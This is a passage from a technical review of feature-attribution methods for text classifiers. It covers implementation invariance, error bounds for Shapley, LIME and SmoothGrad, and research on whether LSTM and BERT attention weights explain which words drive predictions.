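The first version of the example illustrates implementation invariance, the rule that two networks computing the same function must receive identical scores. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this rule because they think the scores should not depend on which parameter setting training reaches. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so several settings can produce the same function, and the random starting point, for example, can determine which one training reaches.

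Attention weights lack this property, as models A and B show, and so does XGBoost's built-in importance. A tree that outputs 1 only when two words are both present can test either word first. If all four combinations of presence and absence are equally common and there are no penalties, the two words tie for the first test, and the algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily. The second test then reduces the squared error by twice as much as the first, so the word tested second gets twice the importance.

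Most of the post-hoc methods discussed so far have the property. Gradients have it because the chain rule gives the same derivative however a network arranges its intermediate steps, and integrated gradients inherit it. SHAP has it too, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). LIME also has it. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) showed that it holds automatically for every method that removes features and records how the output changes.

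Two well-known exceptions are DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass credit back through a network one layer at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks, in which $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The two networks have the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$, because it compares each internal unit's value at the input with its value at the baseline, and the two networks have different internal units. LRP also gives the two networks different scores.

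Exact Shapley values are therefore implementation invariant, but the SHAP scores in the 2019 study may not have been. For the neural networks, Lai and colleagues adapted Deep Explainer, which builds on DeepLIFT. Its scores can depend partly on a network's architecture, which fits with SHAP's less consistent smoothing.

### Nearly equal outputs

Two classifiers trained separately practically never compute exactly the same function, so invariance alone says nothing about them. Suppose instead that the outputs of two models differ by at most $e$ on every masked version of a text. A word's marginal contribution, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, is the difference between two outputs, so it differs by at most $2e$ between the models. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions, with weights that add up to 1, and therefore

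$$|\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(f')|\le 2e.$$

If one word's score is more than $4e$ above another's in the first model, it is also higher in the second, because each score can move by at most $2e$. The same is true of rankings by absolute value, which the 2019 study used. (For signed scores a gap of $2e$ is already enough, because the outputs with both words or with neither cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.)

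Other removal methods have similar guarantees. Lin and colleagues write each method as a fixed linear combination of the outputs on masked inputs. Their figures work out to the same limit of $2e$ per word for occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. The limit is $e$ for RISE, which averages the outputs over the masked inputs that still contain the feature.

These guarantees cover little in practice. If $e$ is 0.01, meaning the predicted probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point, they cover only gaps above 0.04. The scores in a text add up to at most 1, so the average score in a review with 100 different words is at most 0.01, and only a few words are likely to stand out by that much. The guarantee is useless for the SVM and the LSTM. The SVM's artificial probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, so the two models differ by at least 0.399 on any copy where the LSTM gives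 0.6. The limit on the difference between their scores is then about 0.8. The similarity LIME produced for this pair must have come from looser agreement than the bound requires, for instance because differences in opposite directions averaged out over many copies.

### LIME as a weighted sum of outputs

For a given set of altered copies, LIME's regression has an explicit solution. Let $Z$ be a table with one row per copy that records which words are present, $W$ the weights of the copies, $\lambda$ the penalty on large coefficients and $y$ the list of the model's outputs. The coefficients are

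$$\hat\beta=(Z^\top W Z+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top W\,y.$$

Everything to the left of $y$ depends on the text, the copies and the settings, but not on the model. Each word's score is therefore a weighted sum of the model's outputs, with the same weights for an SVM as for an LSTM. If the two models give the same outputs, they get the same scores. A third model that outputs the average of their outputs gets the average of their scores. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* proved that this linearity also holds in the limit of many copies. With the default 5,000 copies and a text of a few dozen different words, the default penalty is small enough to ignore.

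*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a more general version. It considers methods whose scores are linear in the model and converge whenever the outputs of a sequence of models converge uniformly. For continuous models with inputs between 0 and 1, every such score is a weighted integral of the model's output over all possible inputs. The weights depend on the method, the feature and the input being explained, but not on the model.

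LIME's limit on the number of words breaks the linearity, and the analysis of LIME for text leaves this step out. Suppose LIME keeps only the word with the largest coefficient. For a model that computes $3x_1+2x_2$, it keeps the first word, and for one that computes $2x_2+3x_3$, it keeps the third. The average of the two models is $1.5x_1+2x_2+1.5x_3$, for which LIME keeps the second word, even though that word scored zero in both separate explanations.

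The selection step also means that models with nearly equal outputs are no longer guaranteed similar explanations. If two words have coefficients of 0.101 and 0.100 and only one place is left, a tiny difference in the outputs can change which word is selected, and the other word's score falls to exactly zero. Top-$k$ lists have the same weakness under any method.

### Agreement on real texts is not enough

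The arguments so far apply only to models that agree on masked texts, which is a much stronger condition than agreement on real ones. For example, three models of a two-word text could compute $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, where each variable is 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is not. All three models output 1 when both words are present and 0 when neither is, but their Shapley values for the full text are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½).

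If the words are "Hong" and "Kong", which almost always occur together, the three models agree on nearly every real text. The training data don't favor any of them, so three training runs could well produce all three. The models disagree only on texts that contain "Hong" without "Kong", and masking creates such texts.

Post-hoc methods can also make models look less alike than their attention weights do. For example, two models can both give each word an attention weight of 0.5, while the values are 2 and 0 in one model and 0 and 2 in the other. With the zero masking of the first example, the models compute $x_1$ and $x_2$ respectively. SHAP and LIME correctly give them different top words, because each model ignores one of the words. Smoothing is therefore a tendency that depends on the models, not a bias built into methods that use only outputs.

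Lin and colleagues put a number on the gap between real and masked inputs. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between two models on realistic inputs, $B$ the largest size of any output, and $q$ the probability that an input is still realistic after the method has removed some features and filled in replacements. Then

$$|f(x_S)-f'(x_S)|\le q\,\delta+2B\,(1-q).$$

If $q$ is 1, the models are as close on masked inputs as on real ones. If $q$ is 0, the bound is $2B$, which any two models satisfy. A developer can also exploit the difference between real and masked inputs by building a model that relies on a sensitive feature for real inputs but hides this from LIME and SHAP.

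For LIME on text, $q$ is probably close to 0. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) explains that LIME first draws the number of different words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then draws the words themselves. On average, a copy lacks half of the text's different words. Under the default settings, such a copy still counts for half as much as the original. After weighting, the average copy of a long text still lacks nearly 30% of its different words. Few of these copies are texts that anyone would write, and Lai and colleagues don't report how closely their models agreed on them.

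Filling the gaps differently can bring the models' scores closer, for example by replacing a masked word with whatever the remaining words make likely. If "Hong" remains, the method restores "Kong", so all three models output 1 whether the method masks one word or neither, and all three get the same Shapley values, with equal credit for the two words. Lin and colleagues call this strong implementation invariance because models need to agree only on realistic inputs to receive equal scores, whereas the weak form requires agreement on every input.

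The strong form gives "Kong" half of the credit even though the model that computes $x_1$ ignores "Kong" entirely. This is an error if the explanation is meant to describe the model's function, but reasonable if it is meant to show which words in real texts carry the information that the model uses. Estimating the likely replacements is also harder and more prone to error than deleting words.

### Close outputs with distant gradients

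Gradient methods are implementation invariant, but they can give very different scores to two models with nearly equal outputs. Suppose we add $0.01\sin\bigl(1000(x_1-x_2)\bigr)$ to the output of any model with two inputs. No output changes by more than 0.01. But where $x_1=x_2$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ rises by 10 and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ falls by 10. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) follow this line, so their scores also change by 10 and −10. Shapley values with the same baseline change by less than 0.01.

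Something similar happens in real networks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image a very short way towards a noisy copy of itself and plotted the derivatives for one pixel. A person could not tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image on the way correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

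$$\text{SG}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla F(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. They judged both by eye because nobody knew which pixels mattered to the network. "Smooth" here refers to averaging one model's gradients over nearby inputs, whereas Lai and colleagues described similarity between models.

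The two turn out to be related, though. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that with enough copies the score of feature $i$ approaches

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}\bigl(a_i,F(a)\bigr)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $a$ is a random noisy copy of the input and $a_i$ its $i$-th feature. This expression contains the model's outputs but no gradients. It is also the result of fitting a straight line to the outputs on the noisy copies, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs that they call C-LIME. When they applied both methods to small neural networks trained on data about company bankruptcies and online shopping, the scores nearly matched from about 100 copies.

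Because the averaged gradient depends only on outputs, it behaves like the removal methods. If two models' outputs differ by at most $e$ everywhere, then by the formula their SmoothGrad scores differ by at most about $0.8e/\sigma$. In the sine example with $\sigma=0.1$, this limit is 0.08 instead of 10, and the actual difference is practically zero because the waves cancel in the average. More noise gives a tighter limit, but it also averages over inputs further from the one being explained.

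The result does not apply directly to the LIME scores in the 2019 study. C-LIME adds continuous noise, gives every copy the same weight and has no selection step, whereas LIME for text deletes whole words. For a text model, SmoothGrad would have to add noise to the word vectors.

### Similarity that the method supplies

LIME and SHAP explain every model's predictions as a sum of word scores, which can hide important differences between models. The following three models compute different functions of two words, but SHAP gives each word a score of ½ in all three.

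| Model | Neither word | First word only | Second word only | Both words | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word counts for half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| Both words are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| Either word is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ |

A simplified LIME, which fits a linear model to these four outputs with equal weights, also gives each word a coefficient of ½ in all three models. Only the intercept differs, and LIME's word lists don't include it. The post-hoc methods give a similarity score of 1 whether the difference they remove has no effect on any output, as between models A and B, or changes the prediction whenever a single word is missing, as it does here.

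However, the common form alone cannot make word lists alike. The models that compute $x_1$ and $x_2$ are already sums of word scores, yet their lists are opposite. The form removes only the part of a model's behaviour that a sum of word scores cannot express.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, worked this out for eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They define local function approximation as the search for the simple model $g$ that best imitates the model $f$ near an input $x_0$:

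$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\,\bigl[\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)\bigr].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input and $\ell$ measures the error. In all eight methods $g$ is linear. LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features on and off and compare outputs. Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero by a random factor and compares gradients. SmoothGrad can be derived by comparing gradients under added noise. DeepLIFT and LRP don't fit the scheme, because their scores depend on how a network implements its function.

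An explanation based only on outputs reflects only how the model responds to the chosen changes to its input. Han and colleagues give the example of a model that computes $\sin(wx)$, explained at a point where $wx$ is a multiple of $\pi$. The output is 0 whether the feature is switched on or off, so LIME and Kernel SHAP would give this model the same scores as one that always outputs 0, although the two models differ almost everywhere in between. This problem matters less for word models, since a word is either present or absent, but a model may still respond to a synonym or a change in word order, and deleting words tests neither.

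They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits a model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear approximation over all inputs. Every such explanation therefore fails somewhere unless the model is linear. As a result, two models can look alike in the neighbourhood that LIME uses and different in another, and both comparisons can be correct. The settings can also change the explanation of a single model. In one example from *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the score of the word "came" changes from negative to positive as the neighbourhood widens. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient for linear models, but that poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

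The input is another source of shared scores. Han and colleagues showed that for a linear model, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients all return the coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, at least with a baseline of zero. Consider two linear models with coefficients (2, 1) and (1, 2), and an input of (1, 5). The coefficients rank the features in opposite orders, but the products are (2, 5) and (1, 10), so the second feature comes first in both. That feature does contribute more to both outputs, but the agreement comes from its large value rather than from anything the models have in common. Smilkov and colleagues noticed the same effect in images, where multiplying by the pixel values can produce an edge in the map that isn't in the gradients.

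Taimeskhanov and Garreau showed that this factor is hard to avoid. They considered methods whose scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, are zero for features with no effect, and are linear in the model. For a smooth model, these scores equal the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the model's curvature limits the remainder. For nearly linear models, all such methods therefore give nearly the same scores, and all include the shared factor, the input's distance from the baseline.

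In text, repetition may have a similar effect. LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so deleting a frequent word changes the text more, whichever model is being explained. In the burrito review, "and" occurs three times, which may be why it is on all four LIME lists. The attention scores are averages over a word's occurrences, so repetition doesn't raise them in the same way. One review can't show how much of LIME's smoothing comes from repetition, but a comparison limited to words that occur once would.

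Two models that receive the same explanation for one input may still behave differently on others. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from all functions in some class that give the observed prediction, and keep those that would also receive the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if, with some positive probability, the remaining functions can label a random sample of inputs in fewer ways than the original set could. By this definition, SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Both become informative for simpler functions, such as shallow trees for SHAP, and functions with small gradients and little curvature for gradients.

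The negative results also extend to any finite number of explanations, so comparing the lists for hundreds of texts would not solve the problem. However, the results concern tabular data and the most that an explanation can rule out, and trained classifiers are far from arbitrary functions. An SVM and an LSTM with the same top words may well behave alike on most texts, but the matching lists don't guarantee it. The evidence would have to come from the models' predictions on those texts.

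## LSTM experiments on hidden states that mix words

LIME may have brought the LSTM's top words closer to the SVM's by correcting an error in attention. That error could come from either diffuse weights, which are so nearly even that the ranking of the words is almost arbitrary, or mixed hidden states, which carry so much information from other words that they no longer represent the words at their own positions.

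If attention is a poor guide to the important words because its weights are diffuse, forcing the network to concentrate its attention on a few positions should make it a better guide. If the problem is that the hidden states mix words, concentrating attention should do little, and keeping the hidden states distinct should help. Researchers have tried both approaches, following a 2019 dispute over whether attention explains anything.

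### The 2019 dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions, so every hidden state can depend on every word. They compared the attention weights with two post-hoc rankings of the words, one by the size of each word's gradient and one by leave-one-out score, the change in output when a word is removed. They also trained a simpler network that computes each hidden state from its own word alone. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between attention and each ranking for each of the two classes.

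| Dataset | LSTM, gradients | No mixing, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.32 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.36, 0.42 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.30, 0.43 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.75 | 0.06, 0.20 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.41, 0.45 |

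Attention matched the gradients much better in the network without mixing. Part of this contrast follows from the method, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients. With $x_t$ for the input at position $t$, $\theta$ for the classifier's weights and $y$ for its output, the gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}\;\propto\;\sum_s a_s\;\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}.$$

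Without mixing, only the term $s=t$ remains, so each word's gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor, and the gradient and attention rankings tend to agree. In an LSTM, each word's gradient depends on the attention weights of all positions. Leave-one-out scores let the attention weights change, and their correlation with attention was also about 0.375 higher on average without mixing.

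In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its positions 100 times and recorded the median change in output. In one negative film review, the LSTM gave a high weight to "waste", but shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The output often hardly changed even in texts where a single position had held most of the weight. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis.

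They then searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For the film review, they found weights that favoured "was" over "waste" and gave the same output of 0.01. They measured the difference between sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most 0.69. Many texts had alternative weights with a divergence close to this maximum.

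Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion by erasing attention weights. They set the weights to zero from the highest down, rescaling the rest to add up to 1, until the model's decision changed. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but seldom changed the decision by itself. They also removed weights in the order of the gradient with respect to each weight. In every model whose hidden states mixed words, the gradient order needed fewer removals to change the decision on some texts and the attention order needed fewer on others, but the first group was at least 1.6 times as large.

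Serrano and Smith also varied how far the mixing reached. Some of their models used a recurrent network similar to an LSTM over the whole text, some mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and some did not mix words. Among models with a single attention layer over all words, the share of positions that had to be removed was largest with the recurrent network, much smaller with local mixing and smallest with none. Without mixing, attention generally ranked positions at least as well as the gradients did.

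The models without mixing were less accurate, scoring 58.2% on Yelp's five-star ratings against 62.3% for the recurrent version. Their decisions also changed sooner when positions were removed at random, so this fragility partly explains why they changed so quickly when positions were removed by ranking. But fragile decisions change sooner under every ranking, so fragility doesn't explain why attention caught up with the gradients.

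Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched separately for each text, which gave them a great deal of freedom in choosing weights. They had not shown that any single network would produce such weights for all texts.

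Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to imitate an LSTM's predictions with different attention weights. This worked, though less dramatically than searching separately for each text. The attention of one network for film reviews diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. They also trained eight LSTMs from different random starting points. Attention weights varied surprisingly little between the eight on SST, but varied a lot for patients without diabetes.

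Two of their other tests help distinguish between the explanations. In one, they trained LSTMs with equal attention weights on all positions, and the F1 score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews, from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. An LSTM can thus do most of the processing needed for classification in its hidden states, so selecting positions with attention adds little.

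In the other test, they gave attention weights from various sources to a simple network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with weights from an ordinary LSTM, and 0.700 with weights from an LSTM trained to have unusual attention. Ordinary LSTM attention therefore contains information about which words are useful for the task, though it may not show how much the LSTM itself depends on them.

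### How similar are the hidden states?

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, suggested a geometric reason why shuffled attention weights change so little. If all the hidden states point in similar directions, any weighted average of them points the same way too. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean $\bar h$ of all $n$ states:

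$$\text{conicity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(h_i,\bar h)$$

Suppose two hidden states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their mean is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it, so the conicity is 0.995. Attention weights of (0.9, 0.1) give the average (1, 0.08), and weights of (0.1, 0.9) give (1, −0.08). The word with the most weight has changed, but the vector that reaches the classifier is nearly the same. If the states were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same two sets of weights would give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are very different.

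In ordinary LSTMs, average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 datasets. It was 0.68 on SST and 0.69 on film reviews, compared with 0.25 and 0.08 for vectors with random directions. These states are far less alike than those in the example, since a cosine of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40° and 0.43 to about 65°.

Conicity is also an imperfect measure of mixing. Adding the same large constant vector to every hidden state would bring conicity close to 1 without moving any information between words. Similar averages also lead to similar outputs only if the classifier doesn't magnify the difference between them. A classifier that multiplied the second coordinate by 100 would produce 8 and −8 from the two averages in the example. So high conicity needs support from experiments that change the hidden states or the attention weights.

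### Training LSTMs to keep hidden states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues built two such LSTMs. The orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden state the part that points in the direction of the mean of the earlier ones:

$$h_t=\hat h_t-\frac{\hat h_t\cdot m_t}{m_t\cdot m_t}\,m_t,$$

where $\hat h_t$ is the state an ordinary LSTM would compute and $m_t$ is that mean. The diversity LSTM is more flexible. It has the ordinary design, but its training loss includes a penalty proportional to conicity. The table compares it with an ordinary LSTM, using Pearson's $r$ for the correlations between attention and the post-hoc scores.

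| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with gradients | Correlation with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.53 → 0.06 | 95.60 → 95.40 | 0.55 → 0.79 | 0.40 → 0.79 |
| SST | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.79 → 79.95 | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.62 → 0.79 |
| IMDB | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.49 → 88.54 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.78 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.46 → 0.09 | 88.54 → 90.09 | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.43 → 0.66 |
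| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.23 → 76.96 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.26 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.07 → 58.19 | 0.58 → 0.75 | 0.45 → 0.66 |

The correlation with gradients rose on average by a relative 65% across the 14 datasets. Much of this average comes from a few tasks where the correlation started near zero. On one question-answering task, it rose by more than 300%, from 0.16 to 0.70. The median increase was about 31%, and the average over the eight text classification tasks was about 30%. The correlation fell only on SNLI.

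The improvement also depends on the measure. On Yelp, Pearson's $r$ between attention and integrated gradients nearly doubled, but when Mohankumar and colleagues turned the scores into shares and compared them by Jensen–Shannon divergence, the gap stayed at 0.19.

Attention also moved to different kinds of words. On Yelp, punctuation makes up 11.0% of the text but received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention, compared with 3.1% of the diversity LSTM's. On Amazon reviews, the share fell from 34.0% to 13.8%. Adjectives received about 50% more attention in the diversity LSTM across the four sentiment datasets. The ordinary LSTM's weight on punctuation wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the hidden state at a full stop can summarize the sentence before it, but a heat map that shades the full stop would still mislead readers.

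In other tests, shuffling the diversity LSTM's attention weights altered its outputs considerably, and in most tasks Mohankumar and colleagues had to erase far fewer positions to change a decision than with the ordinary LSTM. They also trained a separate network to pick out a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict accurately. On SST, those words received 34.8% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 62.4% of the diversity LSTM's. Annotators comparing the two models' heat maps for the same Yelp review preferred the diversity LSTM's in 72.3% of cases, although this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

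The explanations may have improved partly because the model became simpler. On SST, the diversity LSTM was no more accurate than a network that ignores context, which reached 80.05%, so it may have become easier to explain there by losing most of its use of context. This can't fully explain the gains on Yelp, where the context-free network was less accurate than the diversity LSTM, at 92.85%.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, independently tested mixing with a different penalty, called tying, which keeps each hidden state close to the vector of the word at its position. When they shuffled the attention weights after training, the F1 score on SST fell by 5.0 points for an ordinary LSTM (from 84.2) and by 18.0 points for a tied one (from 83.5). On film reviews, the drops were 13.4 and 43.3 points.

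They also showed why an ordinary LSTM can be so indifferent to its weights. The classifier after the attention layer is linear, so its total score is

$$\sum_s a_s\,p_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the score it would give if all the attention were on position $s$. If every $p_s$ is equal, the total is the same for any weights, however concentrated they are. Ordinary LSTMs came close to this when they were confident. On AG News, classifying from one hidden state at a time gave an average probability of 0.887, as if nearly every position already contained the answer. Tying lowered the average to 0.615, so neutral words stayed closer to the undecided value of 0.5.

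Tutek and Šnajder also tried attaching the word vector to the hidden state, which guarantees that the hidden state retains its own word's information. On SST, AG News and film reviews, these models were about as insensitive to shuffling as ordinary ones. The rest of the hidden state could still carry the answer from the whole text. Reducing this shared information did make attention matter.

Adding LSTM layers had the opposite effect to tying. In a preliminary experiment on SST, shuffling the weights of an ordinary LSTM lowered performance by 5.0 points with one layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. The weights may have mattered less because extra layers give the network more opportunity to mix words.

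### Making attention sparse

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, changed the weights instead. They replaced the usual formula with sparsemax, which converts the raw attention scores to the nearest set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, usually with many exact zeros. If diffuse weights were the main problem, sparsemax should have brought attention closer to the words that influence the output.

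The table shows their results for bidirectional LSTMs, with ordinary attention before the arrow and sparse attention after it. The correlations are Kendall's tau. The last column measures how evenly the influence on a hidden state is spread over the text's words, from 0 if it comes from a single word to 1 if all words contribute equally.

| Dataset | Attention and words, gradients | Attention and words, leave-one-out | Attention and hidden states, gradients | Spread of influence on a hidden state |
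|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| SST | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.35 → 0.34 | 0.80 → 0.97 | 0.93 → 0.91 |

Once attention was made sparse, it ranked the hidden states almost perfectly. Much of this is automatic, since a state with zero weight contributes nothing to the average. But attention's link to the words stayed weak, falling slightly on film reviews and rising slightly on 20 Newsgroups. SST was a clear exception, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.45, although the correlation with leave-one-out scores didn't improve.

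Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may encourage a network to spread information across more hidden states. The last column offers little support for this in LSTMs, because the spread hardly changed on film reviews and fell slightly on the other datasets. They also report that the words' importance for the final output became more even as attention became sparser. But the correlations they print between sparsity and evenness are negative, which by their definitions would mean the opposite. Neither claim affects the finding that sparsity failed to create a strong link between attention and words.

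### Why mixing explains more

Information passes from words to hidden states, then from hidden states to the output. Attention weights describe only the second step. With sparsemax, they described that step almost perfectly but were still a poor guide to which words mattered, so the remaining problem must lie mostly in the first step. When Mohankumar and colleagues changed the first step, attention agreed better with the words' gradients on 13 of 14 datasets.

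The shuffling experiments also suggest that the hidden states all contain much the same answer. Shuffling nearly equal weights would make little difference anyway, but Jain and Wallace found small changes even where one position had most of the weight, which diffuseness can't explain.

The two studies' effect sizes can't be compared directly because Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's $r$ and Meister and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Mohankumar and colleagues also don't report whether their penalty made attention more concentrated, as the shift away from punctuation might suggest. Training LSTMs with and without the penalty, each with ordinary and sparse attention, would separate the penalty's effect from that of concentrated attention. Given the SST result, diffuse weights may still matter in some short texts. Both studies also judge attention largely by its agreement with other methods,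 and Jain and Wallace did not regard those methods as ground truth.

Mixing may affect those other methods too. When Jukić and colleagues applied the conicity and tying penalties to a bidirectional LSTM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP mostly agreed more with one another. On SST, their average Kendall's tau rose from 0.50 to 0.67 with the conicity penalty and 0.68 with tying. On film reviews, however, the conicity penalty lowered their average Pearson's $r$ from 0.72 to 0.64. Jukić and colleagues didn't include LIME, but mixing could be one reason LIME and SHAP disagreed so much on the LSTM in the study by Lai and colleagues.

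### The missing comparison with an SVM

Mohankumar et al. and Meister et al. each compare different methods within one model. Neither group tested whether separated hidden states make an LSTM's attention more like an SVM's coefficients, which is the comparison that matters for smoothing. More attention to adjectives and less to punctuation would probably raise the overlap between the two on sentiment tasks, but this is a guess.

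Later work has mostly addressed other questions. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey by Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) whose current version covers papers up to 2025, still treats it as debatable whether attention is an explanation. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) tests plausibility by comparing the attention between two LSTMs with human annotations and a simple heuristic. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the earlier studies largely concerned classifiers, and examines transformers that generate text, whose hidden states also mix words.

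*CVTA* (2026) applies Serrano and Smith's erasure method to a new model for irregular time series. It removes the three variables with the most attention, compares the effect with that of removing the three with the least, and concludes that the attention weights are faithful. This test is fairly easy to pass. Serrano and Smith's own models usually depended more on the position with the highest weight than on a random one, even though attention ranked the positions poorly overall.

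The missing experiment is to train an SVM, an ordinary LSTM and a diversity LSTM on the same Yelp reviews and compare their top ten words. If the diversity LSTM's attention list matched the SVM's list much more closely than the ordinary LSTM's did, mixed hidden states would be a likely cause of the gap in the 2019 study.

The penalty changes the model as well as its attention, and an LSTM that makes less use of context may have become more like an SVM. The experiment should therefore compare the models' LIME lists too. If the overlap with the SVM rose for attention but stayed the same for LIME, the penalty would probably have made attention reflect the model more accurately without changing the model much. If the overlap rose for both, the LSTM itself would probably have become more like the SVM.

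Even if each hidden state represented only its own word, attention weights would not be equivalent to coefficients. The weight is only one factor in a word's contribution, as with models A and B in the two-word example. A fairer comparison with the SVM would rank the words by the size of $a_s\,p_s$, with $p_s$ measured from the classifier's undecided point.

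## Where transformer attention goes and how it can be corrected

A transformer combines information from different words at every layer and has far more attention weights than the LSTMs. Each head of BERT-base computes a weight for every pair of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers. For a text of 100 tokens, the 144 heads produce 1.44 million weights, and a user who wants a list of important words has to reduce these to 100 scores, one per token.

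### Choosing a layer, a head and a row

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages without fine-tuning it. Four attention heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. A head in the eighth layer links direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy. Averaging over heads counts all these patterns equally, though none of them measures how much a word matters to a prediction.

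The user must also choose which token's attention to read. Each row of a head's table holds the weights that one token, the query, gives to all the others. For a BERT classifier, the obvious query is the classification token in the last layer, which Lai and colleagues describe in their 2019 paper. But Clark and colleagues found that its weights are very even, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as equal weights on 49 tokens. Training on reviews may make the weights less even, but if it doesn't, small differences decide which words reach the top ten. Models that generate text have no classification token, so users can average the rows of the generated tokens instead.

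Finally, the user must rejoin the words that BERT has split, which made up about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data. Clark and colleagues, like Lai and colleagues, add up the weights that a word's pieces receive. They also average the pieces' rows, so that every row still sums to 1. Adding up the weights favours words with many pieces. If every token had the same weight, a word split into three pieces would outrank every unsplit word.

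### Weight on separators and first tokens

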